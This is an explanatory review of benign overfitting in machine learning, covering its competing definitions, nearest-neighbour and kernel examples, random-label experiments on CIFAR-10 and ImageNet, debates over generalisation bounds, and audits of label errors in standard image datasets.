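# Benign overfitting in neural networks: what is claimed and how strong the evidence is

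## What benign overfitting means

Benign overfitting occurs when a machine learning model fits its training data perfectly, wrong labels included, and still predicts well on new data. Researchers noticed it in deep neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting millions of numerical parameters until their outputs match a set of examples. The name comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), which traces interest in the puzzle to a 2017 programme at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. By then experiments had shown that ordinary image networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. The name now covers several claims, some much weaker than others, and papers that seem to contradict each other are often about different claims.

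### A small prediction task

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the terms with a small example. A shopper wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is then a point in a square. The shopper has tasted some mangoes and recorded the colour, softness and verdict for each. These records are the training set, and the verdicts are its labels. A learning algorithm turns the records into a classifier, a rule that assigns "good" or "bad" to every point in the square.

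The training error is the share of recorded mangoes that the classifier gets wrong. The true risk is the chance that it gets a new mango from the same market wrong, which is what matters to the shopper. The test error, measured on mangoes kept out of training, estimates the true risk. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training error and the true risk. A classifier overfits when it fits accidental patterns in the records so closely that it does worse on new mangoes, and it underfits when it is too simple to capture the real pattern.

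Suppose there are records of 1,000 mangoes, and colour and softness fully determine whether a mango is good. Someone copying the records flips each label with probability 20%, so about 200 labels are wrong. These errors are called label noise. A classifier interpolates the data if it reproduces all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones. A model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, which here means more than 1,000. Such a model can usually interpolate the data, but it does not have to. Neural networks train in repeated passes over the data, called epochs, and an engineer can use early stopping, which means ending training when error on held-out data is lowest. That point often comes before the network has fitted the wrong labels.

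If the copyist also handles the test records, even a flawless classifier will disagree with 20% of them. That 20% is the Bayes-optimal risk, the lowest expected error any predictor could reach. Excess risk is the amount by which a classifier's expected error exceeds it. Clean test error instead measures predictions against the correct verdicts, so the flawless classifier scores zero. With flip rate p and clean error c, a prediction disagrees with a noisy label when the prediction is right and the label flipped, or when the prediction is wrong and the label did not flip. The total is p(1−c) + (1−p)c, or p + (1−2p)c. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) uses this conversion. Excess risk is therefore (1−2p)c, and it reaches zero exactly when clean error does, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Which scale a paper uses matters when reading its results,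 because at p = 0.2, 68% accuracy on noisy test labels and 80% accuracy on clean ones describe the same classifier.

### Why a perfect fit looks dangerous

Classical statisticians had good reasons to distrust a classifier with no training error. One reason concerns capacity, which is the flexibility of the class of rules that the algorithm can choose from. Straight lines across the mango square form a class with modest capacity, quadratic curves have more, and polynomial curves of every degree are so flexible that some curve fits any set of verdicts. Fitting the observed verdicts with such a class is therefore no evidence of having learned anything about mangoes. The central theorem of statistical learning theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues present it, is that training error becomes a reliable guide to true risk, for every rule in the class at once and whatever the data distribution, if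 and only if the capacity is finite. The smaller the capacity, the tighter the guarantee. The choice of class was traditionally seen as a trade-off, because a class with too little capacity underfits and one with too much lets the algorithm fit noise.

Noise makes matters worse. In the careless copyist example, an interpolating classifier has zero training error and a true risk of at least 20%, so its generalisation gap is at least 20 points however much data it is trained on. The ideal rule has almost no gap, because it gets about 20% of both the training labels and the test labels "wrong". But an interpolating classifier with zero excess risk would still predict as well as any classifier can, despite its gap of 20 points. The theorem gives the conditions for a guarantee that holds in the worst case over all distributions, and a method may do well on a particular problem without that guarantee.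 The expectation that such a method will do badly was a widely taught intuition. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, quotes a standard textbook's claim that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

Curth also offers an explanation of where the intuition came from. Much of classical statistics studied prediction at the same inputs that appeared in training, with only the noisy outcomes drawn afresh. In that setting, interpolation always harms prediction. Suppose the model predicts a number, and each observation is the true value plus independent noise of variance σ². An interpolating model outputs the old observation, including its noise. Its error against a new observation is the difference between two independent noise terms, which has variance 2σ², compared with σ² for the best possible predictor. This is true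 of every interpolating model, however it was built. The same reasoning applies to the mangoes. If the shopper meets an identical mango and the copyist records it again, the old and new verdicts disagree whenever exactly one of them is flipped, which happens with probability 2p(1−p), or 32% at p = 0.2.

New mangoes are another matter, because interpolation dictates the classifier's output at 1,000 points and leaves it free everywhere else. Whether overfitting is benign depends entirely on what the classifier does between the training points. (Curth adds that in some applications the old inputs do come back, for instance when a survey rounds a continuous measurement to two categories and so gives different people the same record. There the classical worry stands.)

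### The nearest-neighbour rule

The one-nearest-neighbour rule is a simple example of what happens when noisy labels affect predictions between training points. It gives each new mango the label of the most similar mango on record. The rule automatically interpolates the training data because each recorded mango is its own nearest neighbour.

As the number of records grows without limit, the nearest record to a new mango gets closer, until the two almost certainly have the same true quality. The only remaining errors come from the copyist, who flipped the nearest record's verdict with probability p, so the clean test error tends to p. When the test labels are noisy too, the prediction is wrong if exactly one of the two verdicts, the record's or the new mango's, is flipped, so the error tends to 2p(1−p). *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, by Kornowski, Yehudai and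 Shamir, states the result in this form and credits it to a 1967 paper by Cover and Hart. With p = 0.2, the error tends to 32% on noisy labels and 20% on clean ones, while a benign method would reach 20% and 0%.

More data does not help, because the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the number of records. A million records would contain about 200,000 wrong labels. Each would create a small patch of the square where the rule gives the wrong answer, and together these patches would still cover about a fifth of the mangoes a shopper might come across.

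These figures assume that colour and softness determine quality exactly. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives the general limit as 2E[η(1−η)], where η is the probability of a given label at a given input and E is the average over inputs. This limit is never more than 2R*(1−R*), where R* is the Bayes-optimal risk, and the mango task with its copyist exactly equals that bound. If the best rule erred on 5% of mangoes even without a copyist, the bounds proved in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (Gao, Yang and Zhou, 2016) would put the limiting error on unflipped labels between 23% and 26%. The theorem also includes a term for finite data, which shrinks very slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. Halving it takes 8 times as many records when each mango is described by two numbers, and 2,048 times as many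 when each input has ten. This is an upper bound and real data may behave better, but it is a reason for care in applying any of these limits to a dataset of fixed size.

An old remedy is to take a majority vote among several neighbours. If five neighbours vote, all close enough to share the new mango's true quality, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time at p = 0.2. With 25 neighbours, it is wrong less than once in 2,000 times. Gao and colleagues prove that the clean error falls to the best achievable value when the number of voters grows with the data but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of it. However, this rule does not interpolate, because correct neighbours usually outvote the flipped labels in the training data, which leaves the training error near 20%.

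A method that overfits benignly has to combine the two behaviours by outputting the wrong verdict exactly at a mislabelled mango and the right one almost everywhere around it. Curth borrows the term "spiked-smooth" for predictors of this shape. One long-standing example predicts a weighted average of all the recorded labels, where a label's weight goes to infinity as the distance to its record goes to zero. At a recorded point, that point's label therefore determines the prediction, but a short distance away it is only one of many labels that contribute.

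### Four claims under one name

The weakest claim, which nobody disputes, is that overparameterised networks generalise well. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, point out that CIFAR-10, a common test set for image recognition, has 60,000 images, while the best networks for it had at least 1.5 million parameters. Wen and colleagues call this "benign overfitting" in their opening paragraph, where they also observe that many state-of-the-art models do not interpolate their data. An early-stopped network with ten times more parameters than examples may never have fitted a wrong label, so its good performance is little evidence of how much fitting wrong labels harms performance.

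A stronger claim is that networks with zero training error generalise well. These networks interpolate the training data, but the data may contain no noise. If every label is correct, a perfect fit matches the true labels, and even the one-nearest-neighbour rule generalises well. In the mango example without the copyist, its error tends to zero as the training set grows.

Wen and colleagues use a third claim, that "validation performance does not drop while the model fits more training data points". This claim compares a network with its own earlier state, and it can fail where the first claim holds. They trained an image network on the large ImageNet collection for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and the network performed best in the middle of the run.

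The fourth claim is benign overfitting in the strict sense, which comes from Bartlett and colleagues. They ask when a model can fit all the noise in the labels "without harming prediction accuracy". They measure the harm by excess risk, which must go to zero as the training set grows. If the excess risk stays above some positive constant, however small, the overfitting is not benign in this sense. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) uses this criterion to rule out benign overfitting for a broad family of regression problems.

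A model can satisfy all three of the weaker claims and fail the strict one. Suppose the copyist flips only 1% of verdicts, and the nearest-neighbour rule takes in the records a page at a time. Its training error falls as it does so, reaching zero on the last page. Its accuracy on held-out mangoes rises on average with each page, because the nearest record becomes less likely to lie on the wrong side of the true boundary. With enough pages, it ends near 99% on clean labels and 98% on noisy ones. A network that behaved like this would be overparameterised, interpolating and accurate, and its held-out accuracy would never have fallen. But its error on clean labels would settle at 1%, all of it caused by the flipped labels, and more data would not remove it.

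Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is not the strict one, because a real dataset has a fixed size and so no experiment can show the excess risk going to zero. They use two measurable substitutes. They train for at least three times as long as usual instead of forever, and they measure the drop in accuracy from the best epoch to the last instead of the gap between the last epoch's risk and the Bayes-optimal risk. The second substitution is riskier because it depends on the network coming close to optimal at some point during training, which their theorem shows for a simple linear classifier with early stopping. It fails in the page-by-page example, where accuracy is best at the end of training, so the measured drop is zero although the true shortfall is about one point. A flat validation curve is therefore weak evidence for the strict claim. A clear fall in accuracy is more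 informative, provided it persists as the dataset grows.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Failing the strict test can mean a loss of one point or a total collapse. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, introduced a vocabulary for the difference. They consider a learning procedure, meaning a recipe that specifies which model to produce from a training set of each size n. (The recipe may call for a bigger network when there are more data.) Let R_n be its expected risk with n examples and R* the Bayes-optimal risk. What matters is where R_n goes as n tends to infinity:

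| | Regression, squared error | Classification, K equally common classes | Two classes, clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | R_n → R* | R_n → R* | 0 |
| Tempered | limit above R* but finite | limit between R* and 1 − 1/K | between 0 and 1/2 |
| Catastrophic | R_n → ∞ | R_n → 1 − 1/K | 1/2 |

1 − 1/K is the error rate of guessing at random among K classes, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The last column gives the version that Kornowski and colleagues use for two-class problems with flipped labels. Every procedure belongs in one of the three rows, except in unusual cases where the risk does not converge.

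Fitting a curve through noisy points can be tempered, catastrophic or benign. Joining the points with straight segments is tempered, because the line wobbles with the noise but stays near the truth. Passing a single high-degree polynomial through all of them is catastrophic, because the curve swings wildly between the points. The weighted average with infinite weights at the data points is benign. Among classifiers, one-nearest-neighbour is tempered. Its error in the mango task approaches 32%, which is between the optimal 20% and the 50% expected from guessing.

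Mallinar and colleagues compare procedures using a noise profile, a plot of clean test error against the share of training labels that were corrupted. A benign procedure's profile is flat at zero as long as fewer than half the labels are corrupted, while one-nearest-neighbour's is a straight diagonal line. They plotted profiles for a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 training images. As the training set grew, the error fell towards zero for a voting rule whose number of voters grew slowly with the data, but not for one-nearest-neighbour. The paper also builds on an observation in *Distributional Generalization* (2020) and reports that neural networks trained to interpolate noisy labels are tempered too.

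A procedure counts as "tempered" whether its error ends a tenth of a point above the optimum or just below that of random guessing, so the label is of little practical use without the error figure. The definitions also include procedures that do not interpolate. A straight line fitted to a curved boundary underfits, but it counts as tempered because its limiting error is above the optimum. Mallinar and colleagues reserve "overfitting" for procedures that interpolate and use "fitting" for the rest, so the voting rule is a case of benign fitting.

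The limit "as n tends to infinity" can also be taken in different ways. Mallinar and colleagues hold the task fixed and add data, which is closer to what happens when someone collects more photographs of the same things. In many proofs of strict benign overfitting, the number of input dimensions grows with the data, often faster. The same method can therefore be tempered in the first setting and benign in the second without contradiction.

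### The dispute over the name

Some researchers object to the phrase "benign overfitting". Muthukumar and colleagues wrote of "harmless interpolation" in the same year that Bartlett and colleagues published their paper on benign overfitting. Curth argues that overfitting cannot be benign by definition, since a dictionary entry for the statistical term already includes the likelihood of failing on new data. Curth prefers "benign interpolation", because "interpolation" describes how a model fits its training set without implying harm. Sterkenburg and colleagues adopt this term for the same reason. The objection also has a technical basis, since Efron and Tibshirani defined the amount of overfitting in 1997 as the prediction error minus the training error. By that measure, any model that interpolates the copyist's records overfits by at least 20 points, even if it predicts as well as possible.

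The argument for the new name is sound, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the old name. Curth applies "benign interpolation" to interpolating models that predict well, even if their excess risk does not go to zero in the limit. Sterkenburg and colleagues take good generalisation to mean a small generalisation gap, which their own calculation rules out for any interpolating model when the labels are very noisy. With either name, readers still have to check whether the training labels contained noise, and whether the result was compared with the best possible predictor or only with an earlier epoch.

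## The first experiments, in which networks fitted random labels

### Networks larger than the data require

A common explanation of why neural networks generalise was that their limited size kept their capacity low. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, tested this explanation by training steadily larger networks, each with a single hidden layer (a row of simple computing units between input and output). They shrank the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 100 pixels and trained with no explicit safeguard against overfitting, using stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

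On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit all 50,000 training images. If size were what kept overfitting in check, extra units should then have made predictions worse. Test error kept falling instead, and it did not rise even once the weights outnumbered the training examples. (With 100 inputs and ten outputs, each hidden unit brings 110 weights. The 32-unit network therefore had only 3,520, so it interpolated without being overparameterised. It takes about 455 units to pass 50,000 weights.)

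Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks did better only because they could express the true rule more closely. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label to match its output, so any network of at least that size could express the true rule exactly. Test error still fell as they added hidden units. They then changed 5% of the labels at random and again saw no significant overfitting.

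The 5% experiment comes closest to a test of benign overfitting, but it is a weak test. It compares large networks with smaller ones, not with the best possible predictor. At 5% noise, even the one-nearest-neighbour rule would lose only about five points of clean accuracy because of the wrong labels, and the gains from adding units could hide a loss that small. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded only that something other than size was limiting the networks. They suggested that training itself favours solutions with small weights, and called this implicit regularisation because it had not been explicitly added.

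### Random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, asked how much a standard network can memorise. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. They also trained plain networks on CIFAR-10, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units and a design that does not take into account how images are laid out. On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, they trained the full-sized Inception V3.

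They prepared the data in six ways:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: with probability p, a class drawn at random replaces an image's label.
- Random labels: a class drawn at random replaces every label.
- Shuffled pixels: a single rearrangement of the pixels applies to all images, including the test images.
- Random pixels: every image gets its own rearrangement.
- Gaussian: random noise with the same mean and variance as the real images replaces the pixels.

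When labels are random, one dog may be labelled "aeroplane" and the next "frog", so a network can fit the labels only by memorising the label of each image. Networks still reached zero training error with the settings used for the true labels, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. Zhang and colleagues had expected training to stall or slow down badly. The error took longer to start falling, but then dropped quickly. The networks also fitted the shuffled and random images. Pure noise was easier to fit than real images with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more from each other than two photographs of dogs do.

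The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with no data augmentation or weight decay (two common safeguards described below).

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
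| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training, and removing it lowered Inception's accuracy by about four percentage points. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task.

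The results on true labels support the claim that networks with zero training error can generalise well, but they also show that zero training error guarantees very little about test accuracy. The plain network with three hidden layers had more parameters than Inception and also fitted the training set perfectly, yet it did 33 points worse on the test images. Training error and parameter count therefore don't show why Inception did better.

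The network's 10% test accuracy after training on random labels was the best possible, because no predictor can beat 10% on ten equally common classes when the labels carry no information. Fitting these labels therefore could not reduce accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test the strict claim of benign overfitting. Training on the true labels doesn't test it either, because few of them are wrong.

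Zhang and colleagues also checked whether regularisers, measures meant to curb overfitting, could explain the good test results. They tested data augmentation (here, training on randomly cropped versions of each image) and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Inception scored 85.75% on CIFAR-10 with neither, 86.03% with weight decay alone, 89.31% with cropping alone and 89.05% with both, so cropping helped far more than weight decay. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay, Inception and the plain networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. This conclusion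 is better supported on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where removing regularisation lowered accuracy by 18 points and the unregularised network was more accurate partway through training than at the end.

### Partly corrupted labels

In the partly corrupted datasets, a randomly drawn class matches the true one a tenth of the time, so the share of wrong labels is 0.9p. Even at p = 0.9, an image has a 19% chance of carrying its true label and a 9% chance of carrying each of the nine wrong ones. The true class is therefore the most likely label at every level of corruption below 100%. With enough data, a strictly benign method's noise profile would be flat up to that point.

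The networks fitted every corrupted training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily with the proportion of randomised labels, p, towards 90%, the error of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks pick up whatever signal remains and memorise the rest by brute force. This looks more like tempered overfitting than benign overfitting, because the memorised labels seem to affect predictions on new images.

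This result is limited as evidence in two ways. First, the test labels may have been corrupted along with the training labels, in which case even an ideal classifier's measured error would have risen to 90%. The updated version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), suggests that the test labels stayed clean, because it describes the main random-label experiment as altering a copy of the training data. Second, corruption removes correct labels as well as adding wrong ones. At p = 0.8, only about 14,000 of the 50,000 labels are still correct, and a network trained on 14,000 clean images would also do worse than one trained on 50,000. The curve covers only one dataset size and does not separate this loss from the harm done by fitting the wrong labels. It is evidence against strict benignity but does not rule it out.

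### Kernel machines do the same

Zhang and colleagues' networks were deep, but depth turned out not to be essential. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found similar behaviour in kernel machines, a much older method. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities,

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x),

where K(xᵢ, x) measures how close the new input x is to the training input xᵢ. To interpolate n labels, one solves n linear equations for the n weights. The solution is also the minimum-norm interpolator. Belkin and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−z‖²/2σ²), which is smooth, and a Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x−z‖/σ), which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide.

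The experiments used six real datasets of images, speech and text. In every case the interpolating solution had the lowest test error or came close to it, and early stopping helped little or not at all. With the Laplacian kernel on greyscale CIFAR-10, test error was 55.86% after one epoch, 48.79% after twenty and 48.75% for the exact interpolating solution.

They then added label noise. The table shows results for MNIST with 15,000 training images, with 10% of the labels in both the training and test sets replaced by random digits. The lowest possible error on the noisy test labels is about 9%, since a random digit matches the original label a tenth of the time. The last column converts the noisy test error e into clean error using (e − 0.09)/0.9, which follows from the same reasoning.

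| Method | Test error, no added noise | Test error, 10% noise | Implied clean error, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, interpolating | 2.39% | 11.41% | 2.7% |
| Gaussian kernel, interpolating | 2.07% | 12.16% | 3.5% |
| One nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 21.21% | 13.6% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 4.32% | 13.06% | 4.5% |

Almost every wrong label that the one-nearest-neighbour rule fitted added to its clean error. The Laplacian kernel machine also fitted the wrong labels, but its clean error rose by only about 0.3 points, a difference that could be chance. Five-neighbour voting was about as robust, but it does not interpolate. Label noise raised the Laplacian kernel's clean error by about two points at 500 training images, and by less with more data. This experiment gives the best support among the early ones for something close to strict benignity. But it used kernel machines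 on an easy dataset, and a trend up to 15,000 images cannot show whether the increase in error would reach zero.

The Laplacian kernel fitted random labels in far fewer epochs than the Gaussian kernel. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel needed 4 epochs to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. Their test errors were similar, so how quickly a method memorises random labels is a poor guide to how well it generalises.

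Belkin and colleagues argued that researchers should explain kernel machines before trying to explain deep networks. In a later survey, *Fit without fear* (2021), Belkin wrote more cautiously that "the jury is still out" on whether kernel learning can fully account for generalisation in neural networks. A kernel machine compares inputs using a similarity measure fixed in advance, whereas a deep network can learn its own.

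### What happened to the capacity guarantees

Classical guarantees have the form

true risk ≤ training error + penalty,

where the penalty grows with capacity and shrinks with the number of examples n. A guarantee is informative only if the right-hand side is below the error of guessing. For an interpolating network the training error is zero, so everything depends on the penalty.

One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class of classifiers can give every possible two-way labelling. If it equals V, the penalty is of order √(V log n / n). Zhang and colleagues proved that even a simple network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then gives the network one hidden unit per input, which switches on just before that input's point. From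 left to right, each point switches on one new unit, whose weight can be set to correct the output there without changing the output at earlier points. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, which have 2,352 coordinates, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of what the tested networks had. A class of networks that can fit any labels on n inputs has a V of at least n, so the penalty exceeds 1 and the bound allows any error rate up to 100%.

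Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the actual training inputs. Assign each input a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the classifier h in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many random draws:

E[ max over h of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n ].

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, which is close to what the random-label experiment tested. A class that fits nearly every random labelling scores close to 1, the maximum. The penalty in the standard bound is at least twice this score, so this bound also guarantees nothing about test error.

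The theorem about 2n + d weights shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that gradient descent finds such weights even for random labels. This matters because the bounds could still apply if gradient descent reached only a small, low-capacity part of the class. Training error would then have to be close to the true risk, which is 90% on random labels. Instead, gradient descent brought training error to zero with the same settings as before.

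Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm instead of the class. It measures how much the algorithm's output can change, in the worst case, when a single training example is replaced. A stable algorithm has a small generalisation gap. But the worst case is taken over all possible labels, so the measure is the same for true and random labels. Inception's gap was 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Any bound that ignores the labels must hold for both, so it cannot be below 90 points even for the true labels. The 2021 version of the paper turns this into a general test, by which a measure that takes the same value on natural and randomised data cannot explain why a network generalises on only one of them.

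Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these results do not contradict the classical theorems, because the networks do not meet the theorems' conditions. But the experiments did remove the usual explanation of why networks generalise. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write that we may learn "nothing at all" about performance on new data from training performance.

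Some bounds do depend on the labels, because their penalty is computed from the trained model, for instance from the size of its weights. A network that memorises random labels may need larger weights and so receive a larger penalty. Belkin and colleagues tested this idea on kernel machines, where the natural measure of size is the norm of the fitted function. They proved that with a Gaussian kernel and n noisily labelled examples in d dimensions, the norm of any function that fits the data with some margin grows at least as fast as A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), for constants A and B. Most available penalties grow as a power of the norm, so they diverge as n increases.

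The theorem is weak evidence at ordinary dataset sizes, because n^(1/d) barely changes when d is in the hundreds. The measured norms are more persuasive. In one artificial dataset, 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while test error stayed close to the best achievable. A bound based on the norm would wrongly predict very high test error. A useful bound would also have to fall between the Bayes-optimal risk and the error of guessing. These are very close when most labels are random, and Belkin and colleagues knew of no bound precise enough.

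### Whether existing theory can cope

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this ever required rethinking generalisation. In Wilson's view, researchers were looking at the wrong part of the existing theory. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a class for everything it could fit. Another long-established type of bound penalises only the classifier that training actually returns. Before seeing the data, one gives each possible classifier h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

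true risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The proof starts with one fixed classifier h, for which the probability that training error understates true risk by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). If t is chosen for each classifier so that this limit equals P(h)δ, the limits sum to at most δ, and so the probability of a failure for any classifier is at most δ. The bound does not depend on the number of classifiers, so a huge class does not loosen it if the selected classifier had a large weight P(h).

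Wilson gives a classifier that compresses to C bits a weight of roughly 2^(−C), so simple classifiers have small penalties. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a formal measure under which such enormous networks are simple, and Wilson proposes compressed size. He cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who used a bound of this kind to guarantee, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6%.

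This approach also passes the random-label test. Someone with the images and a network that has memorised their labels can recover all 50,000 labels, so the network's file must hold at least as much information as the labels, about 166,000 bits on average for ten classes. The penalty is therefore at least 1.07, and the bound gives no guarantee, which is the correct result for random labels.

Wilson adds that simpler models show the same behaviour. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of each term, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a close relative of the kernel machine, reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels, and its test performance declined gradually as the corruption increased.

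The argument is convincing for networks trained on mostly correct labels, but it gives much less support to the strict claim. Wilson defines benign overfitting more loosely, as the ability to fit noise while still generalising well on structured data. If the copyist flipped 20% of the verdicts in the mango records, a classifier that interpolates the records has to encode which verdicts were flipped, and this takes at least 0.72 bits per record on average. The formula above then gives an upper bound on the error of at least 50%, the error rate of guessing, however many records there are. A sharper version for classifiers with zero training error gives about 39%. The best possible risk is 20%, and no bound of this kind could show that an interpolating classifier had come close to it.

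Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a different part of the argument. The classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, whereas Wilson, Belkin and others appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking that property to generalisation. Neither kind of simplicity implies the other. A small class made up entirely of complicated models has low capacity, so the classical guarantee applies to it in full. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension.

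How simple a single model is also depends on how it is described, since a different encoding can make a long description short. Zhang and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem. When they transformed the MNIST images before fitting a kernel machine, the test error halved, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, so the better model was less simple as measured by its norm.

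Wilson relies on a bound that looks like exactly the theorem Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. They answer that it gives a tight guarantee only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weights, which depends on the dataset and which the theorem does not establish. Wilson anticipates part of this objection. The bound is valid for any weights fixed beforehand, and a poor choice only makes it looser. Switching programming languages adds at most the length of a translation program, on the order of kilobytes, which Wilson considers negligible next to datasets that can run to terabytes. It is not negligible for CIFAR-10, however, because with 50,000 examples one extra kilobyte is enough by itself to produce a penalty of about 24 percentage points.

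Wilson is right that a valid guarantee exists for some large networks and needs no new theory, but Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that it does not explain why networks trained on photographs are compressible. Neyshabur and colleagues thought that the training procedure was responsible, because most of the weight settings that fit the data perfectly "would horribly overfit". Wilson believes instead that settings that generalise well take up far more of the space than settings that generalise badly, and cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training error. The resulting networks generalised competitively with normally trained ones. If that holds for large networks, the bias towards simple solutions comes mostly from the architecture, and gradient descent adds little.

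Either way, the preference has to suit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss work by Batterman and Woodward, who attribute the success of deep networks on images to certain statistical regularities in photographs. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard networks works well for image classification but poorly for some tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

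## Standard image datasets, where few labels are wrong

Good test accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that fitting noise is harmless, because few of their labels are wrong. ImageNet has more wrong labels, and networks trained on it for a long time behave differently.

### Counting the wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the test sets of ten datasets. They first used confident learning, which compares each label with the predictions of a network that did not train on that example and flags the labels that the predictions contradict most strongly. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged image. If fewer than three agreed with the original label, it counted as an error.

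| Dataset | Test images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate | Wrong training labels, if the rate is the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 90 of 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 270 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | about 75,000 of 1,281,167 |

(The ImageNet figures are for the validation set, which researchers use for testing because the real test labels are not public. The last column is an extrapolation, and nobody counted those labels.)

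It is hard to tell benign overfitting from tempered overfitting on the original CIFAR-10, because only 0.54% of its training labels are wrong. If wrong labels hurt a network as much as they hurt the one-nearest-neighbour rule, these would lower its accuracy by about half a percentage point. But with 10,000 test images, chance alone can shift a measured accuracy near 90% by about 0.6 points either way. On MNIST, the loss from wrong labels would be even smaller.

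These error rates are lower bounds, since the workers saw only flagged images. The flagging is also imperfect. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognise. Many of the confirmed errors are also disagreements. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, most workers agreed on a different class for only 18, and no answer had a majority for 32.

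A newer audit found an error rate about twice as high for ImageNet. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to review the entire validation set, with suggestions from AI models. The annotators judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some errors are subtle. Five online workers would probably have missed that one snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, a nearly identical American species. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

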